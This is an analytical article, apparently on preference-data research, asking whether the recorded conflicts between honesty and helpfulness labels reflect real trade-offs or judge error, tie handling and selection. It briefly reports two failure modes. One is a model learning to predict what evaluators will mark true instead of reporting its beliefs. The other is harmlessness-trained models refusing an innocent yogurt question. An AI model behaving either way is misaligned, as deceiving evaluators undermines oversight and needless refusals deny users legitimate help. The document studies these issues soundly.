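# Is the conflict between honesty and helpfulness in preference data real, or produced by the judges?

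## What would it mean for honesty and helpfulness to conflict?

A preference dataset contains answers from language models and judgements about which answers are better. Developers use these datasets to turn a model that only predicts text into a chat assistant. Some datasets include separate judgements of qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and the answer judged more helpful is often judged less honest. This pattern could come from the qualities themselves or from the mistakes and habits of the people and programs that judged the answers. Researchers use the word "conflict" for at least four different things, and we need to separate them before we can tell which explanation is right.

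### From prompt to trained model

A preference dataset starts with prompts and two or more answers to each. A judge, either a person or a language model, labels the answers by following a rubric, the written instructions on what to assess and how to score it. Each quality the judge scores is a criterion. Two answers to the same prompt form a response pair.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) built UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, from 63,967 prompts in six public datasets. For each prompt, they randomly chose four models from a pool of 17 with very different abilities and had each write an answer, which gave almost 256,000 answers. GPT-4, the judge, was given all four answers to a prompt together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a rationale for every score. Four answers make six pairs, and on each criterion the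 higher-scoring answer in a pair counts as preferred.

Other teams hire people to judge answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers per prompt for InstructGPT, an early assistant from OpenAI. Any two contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons. Both kinds of judge are still in use. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a figure of speech in research papers, draws on four open preference datasets, two judged by language models and two by people.

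The labels then go into training, usually by one of two routes. Developers can train a reward model, which learns from the labels to score new answers, and then adjust the assistant until its answers score well. Or they can skip the reward model and train on the labels directly. The common method for that, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the preferred answer more probable and the other less so, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. Both routes normally rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into the chance that a judge prefers A to B:

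$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}$$

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The formula assumes that a single score measures an answer's quality for every judge and every purpose, so it does not distinguish a judge who had honesty in mind from one who had helpfulness in mind.

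### What the two words mean

*Truthful AI* (2021) defines a system as honest if it states only what it believes, and truthful if it states only (or almost only) what is true. Neither implies the other. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, and says so, is honest but wrong. If it instead answers "Canberra" because that answer is marked correct, it is truthful on this point but dishonest. The two coincide when a system's beliefs are true.

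Belief also comes in degrees, so Cui and colleagues expect an honest model to know what it does and does not know, and to express its uncertainty. By this standard, a confidently worded guess is dishonest even if it is right.

A judge sees a model's text but not its beliefs. For this reason, InstructGPT's developers could not find a way to measure honesty, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports measures of truthfulness instead. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that researchers can sometimes work out from a model's internals what it assesses to be true, and calls honesty "operationally undefined" where they cannot. For UltraFeedback, Cui and colleagues meant to assess honesty on prompts that come with reference answers, so that the judge could check whether the uncertainty a response expressed fitted its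 accuracy. This is a sensible substitute for checking beliefs, but the resulting "honesty" label concerns whether the response's tone fits the facts.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that training by feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest system, even if every label is correct. In their example, a system answers questions about the weather and earns reward for correct answers. It might learn to report its beliefs, or it might learn to predict which answers its evaluators would mark as true. As long as the evaluators make no mistakes, both policies earn the same reward.

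Helpfulness is ambiguous in a different way. It can mean satisfying the user now or serving the user's interests, including ones the user is not thinking about. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) leans towards the first sense in its evaluation prompts. One prompt told GPT-4 to estimate the chance that a very critical user would feel completely satisfied that the answer served their goals, and a separate prompt told it to count factual errors. A false claim the user would never notice need not lower the satisfaction score. Cui and colleagues mix the two senses, since they told models writing helpful answers to give accurate information and also to be positive and engaging.

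*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who reports tiredness and trouble concentrating. One answer declares the user healthy and recommends sleep; another sends the user to a doctor and lists some frightening possibilities. The first is more pleasant to receive, but the second does far more good if the user is ill. Much of the apparent tension between honesty and helpfulness therefore depends on whether the judge takes "helpful" to mean pleasing the user or serving their interests, since false reassurance can please people while harming them.

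### Four things called conflict

An objective is a quality that training tries to increase, here honesty or helpfulness. There is an **unavoidable conflict** when no answer the model could give to a prompt is best on both objectives. Suppose "helpful" means satisfying the user now, and a user who has written a weak first novel badly wants to hear that it is ready for publishers. The most satisfying answer is praise that the model does not believe, so no answer can be both the most satisfying and fully honest.

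A **pair conflict** occurs when one of two particular answers is truly better on the first objective and the other is truly better on the second. The novelist's prompt need not produce one. If the dataset pairs a false, insulting dismissal with a frank, kind critique, the critique is better on both objectives, and the unavoidable conflict does not appear in the pair.

A **recorded conflict** occurs when the labels for honesty and helpfulness favour different answers, whether or not the labels are right. A pair conflict can go unrecorded if a judge mistakes a fluent, confident guess for knowledge and scores it above a more honest, cautious answer on both objectives. The reverse mistake, recording a conflict that does not exist, matters more here. If one answer is better on both objectives, a single wrong honesty label is enough to cause it.

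Published statistics count conflicts recorded in the labels. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines "preference conflict" by the labels alone. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) uses that definition to calculate a conflict rate, which is the share of response pairs whose labels favour different answers, among pairs labelled on both objectives with no ties. The rate varies widely across datasets and criteria, and it cannot show by itself whether the labels are correct.

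**Training interference**, finally, occurs in a model when training that raises one objective lowers another. Conflicting labels do not always cause this, because under DPO they can cancel out. Suppose helpfulness favours A and honesty favours B, and we train on both labels with equal weight. The labels push the model equally hard in opposite directions, so the combined loss is lowest where the model has not moved at all. Li and colleagues saw something like this when they trained on equal-sized sets in which 0, 30, 60 or 90% of the pairs conflicted. Results on both objectives got worse as the share rose, and at 90% one method did little better than no preference training. The models failed to learn either quality well, whereas interference would have raised one at the other's expense. The experiment is only indirect evidence about honesty, since it paired helpfulness with harmlessness, and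 correctness with verbosity.

A model can also improve in both helpfulness and honesty when the labels for the two conflict. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) selected 7,500 UltraFeedback pairs in which the helpfulness and honesty labels disagree. A multi-objective variant of DPO raised the model's reward-model scores from 0.58 to 0.61 for helpfulness and from 0.30 to 0.34 for honesty. Plain DPO on the pooled labels lowered them to 0.34 and 0.07. The paper presents the 7,500 pairs as a benchmark, but the starting model has the same scores in this experiment as in the main comparison, which suggests that the pairs were used for training and the test prompts stayed the same.

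The training method evidently matters a lot. Interference in the strict sense occurred when Shen and colleagues added up normalised rewards for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness and trained on the sum by reinforcement learning. Helpfulness rose to 0.68, while honesty fell from 0.30 to 0.29 and truthfulness fell from 0.19 to 0.15.

Some apparent interference may come from how it is measured. Tsoi and Dönmez trained models on HelpSteer, a dataset with human scores, and found that correctness and helpfulness rose together. On UltraFeedback, honesty and truthfulness scores fell below the starting model's at every setting, although the honesty and truthfulness labels mostly agreed with the helpfulness labels. But the trained models wrote very long and repetitive answers, averaging up to about 970 words. When the researchers regenerated the answers with a check on repetition, scores on both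 objectives rose by 0.10 to 0.15. They could not tell whether the answers had improved or the scoring model just gave repetitive answers lower scores.

### A conflict that a third answer removes

Suppose a user asks what year a small village's school opened, and the model has no reliable information. Answer A is a confident guess of 1887. Answer B is only "I don't know". Answer C explains that the model has no trustworthy date, suggests checking the regional archive and the school board's minutes, and drafts a short enquiry. Assume that the following scores, out of 5, are correct.

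| Answer | Helpfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| A: confident guess | 4 | 2 |
| B: bare "I don't know" | 1 | 5 |
| C: what is unknown, and how to find out | 5 | 5 |

Answers A and B are in pair conflict because A is more helpful and B is more honest, and a judge who records this has made no error. But the prompt has no unavoidable conflict, because a third answer, C, is more helpful than both and as honest as B.

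A dataset containing only A and B would show a conflict rate of 100% for this prompt. Adding C makes three pairs. A and B conflict, A and C do not, and the pair B and C is not counted because they tie on honesty. The rate is now 50%, although the prompt and the faultless judge are the same. Li and colleagues have models write answers like C for this reason.

The example depends on the second sense of helpfulness. A user who wants a date immediately and will never check it may be happier with A than with C. If that lowers C's helpfulness to 3, A and C also conflict, and none of the three answers is best on both objectives.

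### When the judges disagree with each other

So far each objective has had one correct score. Real judges differ, and their differences can pass for a conflict between objectives.

The simplest way for this to happen is for different judges to label the two criteria. Suppose Maria labels helpfulness and Tom labels honesty, and they compare two answers, D and E. Maria thinks D is better on both criteria and Tom thinks E is better on both, so neither sees a conflict between honesty and helpfulness. But the dataset contains only Maria's verdict on helpfulness and Tom's on honesty, so it records a conflict, with D more helpful and E more honest.

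Differences in priorities have the same effect. Two judges can accept every score in the table and still disagree about A and B. A judge who gives helpfulness 80% of the weight values A at 3.6 and B at 1.8, while one who gives honesty 80% values A at 2.4 and B at 4.2. If they are asked only which answer is better, the first picks A and the second picks B, though both pick C if it is offered. The same judges can also change their choice when their instructions change. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect labels, notes that InstructGPT's labelers put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Labelers who chose A under the first instruction should choose B under the second. Anyone who compared the two sets of labels without knowing that the instructions had changed could mistake the difference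 for a conflict between the answers' qualities, or for carelessness.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for such missing information, which affects the label but isn't available to the reward model. They prove that, given unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, the scores fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula rank answers by how often each wins against the others, averaged over all the judges. If 60% of judges put helpfulness first, A, the more helpful answer, ends up above B for everybody, and the scores don't show that the other 40% had a reason to choose B.

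Weights can matter only when the criteria favour different answers. If D is better on both honesty and helpfulness, every mixture of the two favours D. A judge who picks E must have scored one of the criteria differently, cared about something else such as length, or made a mistake. Buyl and colleagues build their measures on this point by imagining an oracle that judges each principle correctly. When its verdicts on a pair diverge, an annotator's choice reveals a priority. When some verdicts favour one answer and none favours the other, choosing the other counts as arbitrary. The researchers concede that many principles are too vague for such an oracle, and in their experiments GPT-4o stands in for it, so the measures still depend on a judge that can be wrong.

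A more modest test, which needs no oracle, is to have several judges score both criteria on the same response pair. A judge's scores show a conflict between the objectives if they favour one answer on honesty and the other on helpfulness. The test separates this from disagreement between judges, where two judges favour different answers on the same criterion. UltraFeedback has one GPT-4 score per answer and criterion, so this test can't be run on its labels alone.

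## How much conflict do preference datasets record?

In UltraFeedback, the honesty and helpfulness labels favour different answers in 18.1% of the response pairs that have no tie on either objective. Tsoi and Dönmez calculated this rate and six others, each comparing helpfulness with one other objective. Li and colleagues published four more rates.

| Counted by | Dataset | Judge | Objectives | How many | Ties | Conflict rate |
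|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsoi and Dönmez | UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | helpfulness, honesty | 2 | dropped | 18.1% |
| Tsoi and Dönmez | UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | helpfulness, truthfulness | 2 | dropped | 19.2% |
| Tsoi and Dönmez | UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | helpfulness, instruction-following | 2 | dropped | 16.4% |
| Tsoi and Dönmez | HelpSteer | people | helpfulness, correctness | 2 | dropped | 2.7% |
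| Tsoi and Dönmez | HelpSteer | people | helpfulness, coherence | 2 | dropped | 6.7% |
| Tsoi and Dönmez | HelpSteer | people | helpfulness, complexity | 2 | dropped | 20.2% |
| Tsoi and Dönmez | HelpSteer | people | helpfulness, verbosity (longer is better) | 2 | dropped | 22.6% |
| Li and colleagues | HelpSteer | people | not named | 3 | dropped for correctness and verbosity | 11.9% |
| Li and colleagues | HelpSteer | people | not named | 4 | dropped for correctness and verbosity | 15.9% |
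| Li and colleagues | HelpSteer | people | all five HelpSteer criteria | 5 | dropped for correctness and verbosity | 17.9% |
| Li and colleagues | BeaverTails | people | helpfulness, harmlessness | 2 | none, as every label picks a winner | 53.8% |

It helps to know what rate unrelated labels would produce. If two scores had nothing to do with each other, they would favour different answers half the time. Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, worked through the case in which both scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of ρ. Their result implies that

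$$\text{conflict rate}=\frac{1}{2}-\frac{\arcsin(\rho)}{\pi}$$

A correlation of 0 corresponds to conflict in 50% of pairs, 0.7 to about 25%, and −0.7 to about 75%. In UltraFeedback, the same answer wins on both honesty and helpfulness in more than four out of five untied pairs, so the two mostly go together. Shen and colleagues also describe the dataset's objectives as supporting each other in some samples and conflicting in others. Only BeaverTails is above 50%, where the answer labelled more helpful is slightly more likely than not to be the one labelled more harmful.

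### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

The conflict rate depends heavily on whether ties are counted. Judges give whole-number scores on a short scale, so two answers often get the same score. Tsoi and Dönmez had about 344,000 UltraFeedback pairs to train on, but only 182,000 of them had no tie on either helpfulness or honesty. The 18.1% conflict rate is a share of those 182,000. As a share of all the pairs, it is just under 10%.

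Kobalczyk and colleagues treat ties differently in their UltraFeedback experiment, which simulates users who care only about helpfulness or only about honesty. For each objective, they check whether the answer listed first has the higher score, and they call the pair conflicting if this is true for one objective and false for the other. If two answers tie on honesty, the check is false for honesty, so the pair counts as a conflict when the more helpful answer is listed first but not when it is listed second. They kept 35,945 conflicting pairs but don't report how many they started from, so we can't calculate a rate. If we applied their rule to all of Tsoi and Dönmez's pairs, listed in random order, up to half of the tied pairs would count as conflicts, and the rate could be as high as 33%.

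Dropping ties also affects some datasets more than others. The correlation between helpfulness and coherence in HelpSteer is 0.635, the same as between helpfulness and honesty in UltraFeedback. The formula would give a conflict rate of 28% for both, but the actual rates are 6.7% in HelpSteer and 18.1% in UltraFeedback. This is probably because two criteria are most likely to favour different answers when the answers are close in quality, which is also when ties occur. Only a third of HelpSteer's pairs have a winner on both criteria, compared with 53% of UltraFeedback's. The formula is a rough guide at best, because these correlations also reflect differences between prompts.

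The conflict rate also depends on the number of objectives. Li and colleagues count a pair as conflicting if any two of its labels favour different answers, so another objective can add conflicts but never remove one. If coin flips decided every label, the rate would be 50% for two objectives, 75% for three and 94% for five. We should therefore expect some of the rise from 11.9% to 17.9% with almost any extra criteria. *GD²PO* (2026) reports a similar effect in reinforcement learning. When models learned to call software tools, conflicts between rewards were more common early in training with three rewards than with two.

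The two sets of HelpSteer figures are inconsistent. A pair that conflicts on helpfulness and verbosity also conflicts on any longer list of criteria that includes both, so the rate for all five criteria should be at least 22.6%. It is 17.9%, which means the two groups must have counted different pairs. Text length may explain the difference. Li and colleagues removed HelpSteer texts longer than 512 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), and under the same limit Tsoi and Dönmez's rate for helpfulness and verbosity drops to 15.9%. The limit hardly changes the rate for honesty in UltraFeedback, which is 18.6% with it.

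Verbosity also shows how much these figures depend on how we define an objective. If we count shorter answers as better, the 22.6% becomes 77.4%, with the same answers and scores.

Finally, datasets differ in how their answers were produced. In UltraFeedback, each answering model received a randomly chosen principle in its instructions, such as helpfulness or honesty. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* notes that the public release records which answer had which principle. A pair can therefore contain one answer written under an honesty instruction and one written under a helpfulness instruction, which may create conflicts that two ordinary answers would not have. The rate of conflict can also change as a model learns. In *GD²PO*, conflicts faded quickly for some models but lasted longer or peaked later for others. Independent random errors in the labels also push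 any rate towards 50%.

### Very few of the rates concern honesty

Only one of the eleven rates is about honesty, and its labels come from a language model. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* examines one other open dataset with honesty ratings, the Tülu 3 preference mixture, which has about 270,000 pairs. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, judged those pairs. HelpSteer has human judges but no honesty criterion.

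The HelpSteer criterion closest to honesty is correctness, which Li and colleagues describe as factual precision and relevance. False or irrelevant answers are rarely much use, so it isn't surprising that correctness and helpfulness almost always favour the same answer. The 2.7% figure doesn't measure how often people would find a candid "I don't know" less helpful than a confident guess. We also can't attribute the gap between 2.7% and 18.1% to GPT-4, because the criterion and the answers differ as well as the judge.

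The MultiPref dataset is better suited to the question. According to *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), four evaluators compared each of its 10,461 response pairs and labeled helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately. These labels are enough to distinguish a conflict between helpfulness and truthfulness from disagreement between judges, but they still don't cover honesty.

### Does a low rate mean that training can improve both?

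Tsoi and Dönmez calculated their conflict rates to find out whether a developer can tell, before training, if one model could improve on two objectives at once. Their other measure was the correlation between the starting model's scores on the two objectives. To get it, they had the model answer 400 held-out prompts and scored every answer on both objectives with ArmoRM, a reward model that scores different qualities separately. A low conflict rate and a high correlation both suggest that the model will improve on the two objectives together.

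They trained the models with multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), an extension of DPO. The training pairs come from the helpfulness labels, and the second objective enters through a reward model trained on its own labels. For each pair, the method calculates

$$z=\frac{1}{w}\bigl(\beta d-(1-w)m\bigr)$$

The model is then trained to reduce the loss, log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is large when z is negative and close to zero when z is large. Here w is the weight on helpfulness, and d measures how far the model has moved towards the more helpful answer and away from the other since training began. The coefficient β, set to 0.1, scales that movement. The margin m is the more helpful answer's score on the second objective minus the other answer's.

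In this example, honesty is the second objective, w is 0.5, and d is 0 because training has not yet changed the model. If the more helpful answer is also more honest by two points, z is −2 and the loss is 2.13, so training pushes hard towards that answer. If it is less honest by two points, z is 2 and the loss is only 0.13, so training pushes towards it only weakly. With a smaller w, honesty has more influence over which helpfulness labels the model learns from.

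The researchers trained a separate model at each of several weights for all seven pairs of objectives, and trained for verbosity twice, once aiming for longer answers and once for shorter ones. On HelpSteer, correlation and conflict rate predicted the results well. Correctness and coherence had the lowest conflict rates, and their correlations with helpfulness were 0.98 and 0.91. Each improved along with helpfulness at every weight. At a weight of 0.1, for example, helpfulness rose from 0.621 to 0.702 and correctness from 0.636 to 0.706. Complexity had a correlation of only 0.10, and the researchers count both complexity and helpfulness as improved at just two of five weights. Aiming for shorter answers had a conflict rate of 77.4% and produced a clear trade-off. At a weight of 0.1, the average answer shrank from 202 words to 41 and helpfulness fell to 0.573, while at 0.8 answers averaged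 217 words and helpfulness reached 0.696.

On UltraFeedback, honesty dropped from 0.532 to between 0.392 and 0.424, and instruction-following and truthfulness also fell at every weight. This dataset should have been an easy case too, because its correlations were between 0.81 and 0.88 and its conflict rates were below 20%.

This doesn't look like a trade-off, though, because helpfulness also fell in the honesty models, from 0.430 to between 0.388 and 0.428. Honesty scored worst in the models that gave it the most weight. Those models also wrote the longest answers, averaging almost 900 words, against 786 for the model with the least weight on honesty and the best honesty score. Tsoi and Dönmez trained another set of models for helpfulness and harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety-related questions. As they shifted weight towards helpfulness, it rose steadily and harmlessness got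 steadily worse, as normally happens in a trade-off.

### What happened when the models stopped repeating themselves

The long UltraFeedback answers were full of repetition, so the researchers had the same models answer again with a penalty on repeated tokens and a ban on repeating any four-token sequence. Both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15 for every UltraFeedback pair of objectives, while no HelpSteer score changed by more than 0.036. The starting model also answered again under the new settings, which allows a fairer comparison. Each cell below gives the helpfulness score, then the score on the second objective.

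| Second objective | Starting model | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.442, 0.535 | 0.544–0.554, 0.548–0.553 |
| Instruction-following | 0.442, 0.504 | 0.546–0.556, 0.536–0.549 |
| Truthfulness | 0.442, 0.595 | 0.543–0.553, 0.543–0.574 |

With repetition under control, the honesty models beat the starting model on both objectives at every weight, although honesty rose by less than 0.02. The instruction-following models also did so, by a wider margin. Truthfulness, however, stayed below the starting model's level at every weight while helpfulness rose by about 0.10, and it was lowest when helpfulness had the most weight. The apparent conflict between helpfulness and honesty may therefore have come mostly from rambling answers, but a modest conflict with truthfulness might be real.

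Tsoi and Dönmez rightly do not conclude that the objectives are compatible. ArmoRM may simply give repetitive answers lower scores. The new settings also changed the wording and content of the answers along with their length, so we can't tell which change raised the scores. ArmoRM, whose training data include UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, scored the answers both times, and Tsoi and Dönmez recommend a second, independent evaluator. They also trained each model only once, with a single random seed, so they don't know how much the results would vary between runs, and a difference of 0.02 in honesty could easily be chance.

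They say the measurements work for human labels and fail for AI labels. They suspect that GPT-4's scores follow length more closely than the HelpSteer judges' scores do, which would fit the long answers. But they compare only one dataset of each kind, and the training also differed. The HelpSteer models started from Llama-2-7B and trained for 1,000 steps, while the UltraFeedback models started from Alpaca-7B and trained for 400 steps, or about 3,200 pairs. Any of these differences could have contributed to the result.

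A further experiment tested the effect of conflicting pairs more directly, but for instruction-following rather than honesty. The researchers trained the second objective's reward model on either conflicting pairs only or non-conflicting pairs only, and left the helpfulness pairs unchanged. At a weight of 0.1, training on conflicting pairs led to scores of 0.511 for instruction-following and 0.412 for helpfulness, while training on non-conflicting pairs led to 0.475 and 0.451. That comes close to a trade-off, but the two sets also differed in size and content. The resulting answers averaged 212 words in one case and 676 in the other, so length could again explain part of the difference.

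*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) presents a method that selects the pairs likely to teach the model most. When the researchers replaced conflicting pairs with the same number of non-conflicting ones, average reward fell in all nine settings they tried, across PKU-SafeRLHF, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, though the losses on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer were small. If recorded conflicts were mostly labelling mistakes, we might expect reward to rise instead, so the result suggests that conflicting labels contain some useful information. This may hold only when a method chooses among them carefully, since Li and colleagues got worse results when they simply raised the share of conflicting pairs. Higher reward is also weak evidence that the labels are correct. If the reward models learned from labels with the same mistakes, they would give high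 scores to a model that had learned those mistakes.

### Agreement between reward models

Researchers can also compare objectives without using a dataset's labels, by having two reward models rank the same answers. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) did this with answers from a model they had not yet trained for any of the objectives, and measured how often the two reward models ordered a pair of answers the same way. Unrelated scores would agree 50% of the time, and lower agreement means more conflict.

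Reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness agreed on only 26% of pairs in both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Those for helpfulness and humour agreed on 36% of pairs in BeaverTails and 38% in HH-RLHF. For summaries of Reddit posts, reward models for overall quality and faithfulness agreed on 44% of pairs, the highest rate of the three comparisons. Faithfulness, which means adding nothing that the post doesn't state, is also the closest of these objectives to honesty.

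These conflict rates run from 56% to 74%, far above the 18.1% for honesty in UltraFeedback. The choice of answers may be one reason. Lee and colleagues compared answers from a single model, whereas UltraFeedback mixes models of very different ability, and a much stronger model can easily write an answer that is both more helpful and more honest. The judge also matters. On BeaverTails, the conflict rate between helpfulness and harmlessness is 74% with reward models as judges, while Li and colleagues found 53.8% in human labels. The answers also differed between those two measurements, and the file that Li and colleagues link to for their BeaverTails subset is actually PKU-SafeRLHF-10K.

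Some of the 74% on HH-RLHF may come from a fault in the harmlessness reward model. After training with a heavy weight on harmlessness, models refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, but a second one not used in training penalised them. Answering the yogurt question is both helpful and harmless, so a judge that prefers the refusal records a false conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness.

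## Can random error or selection create a conflict?

Random errors can create false conflicts, even though they lack the pattern of repeated mistakes made by a harmlessness judge that rewards refusing a question about yogurt. When the same answer is better on both objectives, one wrong label makes the objectives appear to conflict.

In a pair that truly conflicts, one wrong label hides the conflict by making the labels agree. If the judge gets both labels wrong, the mistakes don't change whether the labels agree. For example, two labels that should both favour one answer will both favour the other.

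Only pairs with exactly one wrong label therefore change the count. Let e₁ be the chance that the honesty label is wrong and e₂ the chance that the helpfulness label is wrong. Assume that these chances are the same for every pair and that the errors are independent, so that a mistake on one label makes a mistake on the other neither more nor less likely. The chance that exactly one label is wrong is

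$$E=e_1(1-e_2)+e_2(1-e_1)=e_1+e_2-2e_1e_2$$

If c is the true conflict rate, the recorded rate combines the true conflicts that survive with the false ones that errors create:

$$\text{recorded rate}=c(1-E)+(1-c)E=c+(1-2c)E$$

If each label is wrong 10% of the time, E is 18%. A dataset with no true conflicts would then have an observed conflict rate of 18%, and one in which 5% of pairs truly conflict would have an observed rate of 21.2%.

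The first figure is almost exactly UltraFeedback's 18.1%, so that rate could have arisen this way. The match doesn't show that it did, because the answer depends heavily on how often GPT-4's honesty and helpfulness labels are wrong, which we don't know.

| Share of each label that is wrong | True conflict rate that would produce 18.1% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 18.1% |
| 2% | 15.4% |
| 5% | 10.6% |
| 8% | 4.8% |
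| 10% | 0.2% |

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested how consistent such judges are by having two smaller OpenAI models compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on that pair. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality and varied the order of the answers, which both make changes of verdict more likely. The models also gave one overall verdict instead of scoring honesty and helpfulness separately. But the measure misses any mistake that a model makes every time. Error rates of 5% and 10% are both plausible for UltraFeedback, and at 5%, more than half of the recorded conflict would be real.

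### What independent errors cannot do

We can rewrite the formula to show how far the recorded rate lies from 50%:

$$\text{recorded rate}-\tfrac{1}{2}=\left(c-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)(1-2e_1)(1-2e_2)$$

If each label is wrong 10% of the time, the rate's distance from 50% shrinks to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of its true size. If either label were a coin flip, the rate would be 50%. As long as each label is wrong less than half the time, both factors are positive, so errors move the rate towards 50% but never past it.

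Independent errors therefore cannot explain the 53.8% conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in BeaverTails. They would make the measured rate lower than the true one. With 10% errors on each label, the true rate would have to be 56.0% to produce the measured 53.8%. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because if the true rate were 50%, the measured rate in a sample of about 10,000 pairs would typically differ from it by only half a percentage point.

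HelpSteer has the opposite problem, because its helpfulness and correctness labels conflict in only 2.7% of pairs. Even if error produced all of these conflicts, E could be no more than 2.7%. If the two labels were equally accurate, each could be wrong in only about 1.4% of pairs.

Human judges are unlikely to be that accurate. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor dataset collected with similar guidelines. Agreement between its annotators was initially only 0.465 for helpfulness and 0.472 for correctness, on a version of Cohen's kappa where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The original HelpSteer had just one annotator per answer. Dropping ties would remove some errors, because fewer than half of HelpSteer's pairs have a winner on both criteria. But the remaining errors must be either very rare or shared between the two labels. Shared errors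 seem more likely, since the same person scored both criteria, and a mistake that raises both scores creates no conflict.

### Close pairs attract most of the errors

Assuming a constant error rate is convenient but unrealistic. The Bradley-Terry formula implies that judges make most of their errors on near-ties, where their choices are close to random.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) tested this with six small language models. The models compared pairs of school texts for readability and pairs of student essays for quality, and saw each pair twice, once in each order. On the readability task, GPT-5.4-mini chose the same text both times in 96% of the pairs that people had rated furthest apart, but in only 66% of the closest pairs. When a model changes its verdict, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, so at least 17% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts on the closest pairs were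 errors, compared with at least 2% on the furthest. Yagubyan's results were also uneven. The two models had median flip rates of only 4% and 6%, but each had a flip rate above 20% on 28% of the questions.

Which pairs the errors fall on affects the conflict rate, even if the average error rate stays the same. Suppose no pair truly conflicts and the judge labels 80% of pairs correctly. The other 20% are so close on both qualities that each label is a coin flip. Each label is then wrong 10% of the time, but the recorded conflict rate is 10%, not the 18% that independent errors would produce, because both labels are often wrong on the same pair and so still agree. If instead 20% of pairs are close on honesty and a different 20% are close on helpfulness, the two labels are never wrong on the same pair, and the rate is 20%.

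Uneven errors also leave a small gap in the argument about BeaverTails. If 20% of its pairs truly conflicted and judges labelled those perfectly, but labelled the other 80% by coin flip, the recorded conflict rate would be 60%. That pattern would be strange, because pairs in which one answer is better on both objectives should be among the easier ones to label.

Errors can cluster by question as well. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, the model credited 10.4% of the points that were missing but rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. The undeserved credit may cancel out if both answers in a pair lack such a point, but if only one lacks it, the worse answer gains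 and will probably gain again whenever the same judge repeats the comparison.

### Noise weakens a correlation without reversing it

Random error has a similar effect on correlations, which the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out in 1904. His formula uses the reliability of each set of scores, meaning the share of their variation that comes from real differences between answers and not from random error:

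$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1\times\text{reliability}_2}$$

Independent errors make each set of scores vary more but don't change how much the two sets vary together, so the correlation moves toward zero.

In UltraFeedback, the helpfulness and honesty scores have a correlation of 0.635. Random error multiplies the true correlation by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities. If each reliability were 0.8, this factor would also be 0.8, and the true correlation would be 0.635 / 0.8, or about 0.79. For bell-shaped scores without ties, this much error would raise the conflict rate from about 21% to 28%. But the factor is never negative, so random error cannot turn a positive correlation into a negative one. A clearly negative correlation between honesty and helpfulness scores in a large dataset would need another explanation.

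The formula also sets a ceiling on the observed correlation. If errors are independent, it cannot exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, even when the underlying qualities are perfectly correlated. If we treat HelpSteer2's initial agreement figures as reliabilities, the ceiling for helpfulness and correctness is 0.47. Clearer guidelines, extra checks and the removal of unreliable annotations eventually raised agreement to 0.79 on both criteria, which gives a ceiling of 0.79. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports a correlation of 0.85 in the original dataset, which is above both ceilings, so the errors were probably not independent.

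This comparison is rough because the agreement figures come from a different set of answers, and reliability depends on how much the answers vary as well as on the judge. In Zhu's simulations, the same error rate of 4.72% gave reliabilities from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how the answers were constructed. HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores were more spread out than HelpSteer's (standard deviations of 1.27 and 0.98), so if anything, the ceiling is probably too high for HelpSteer.

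### How discarding answers creates a conflict

Selection can produce the negative correlation that random error can't. Suppose a model writes 400 answers, 100 of each of four types:

| | Helpful | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | 100 | 100 |
| **Dishonest** | 100 | 100 |

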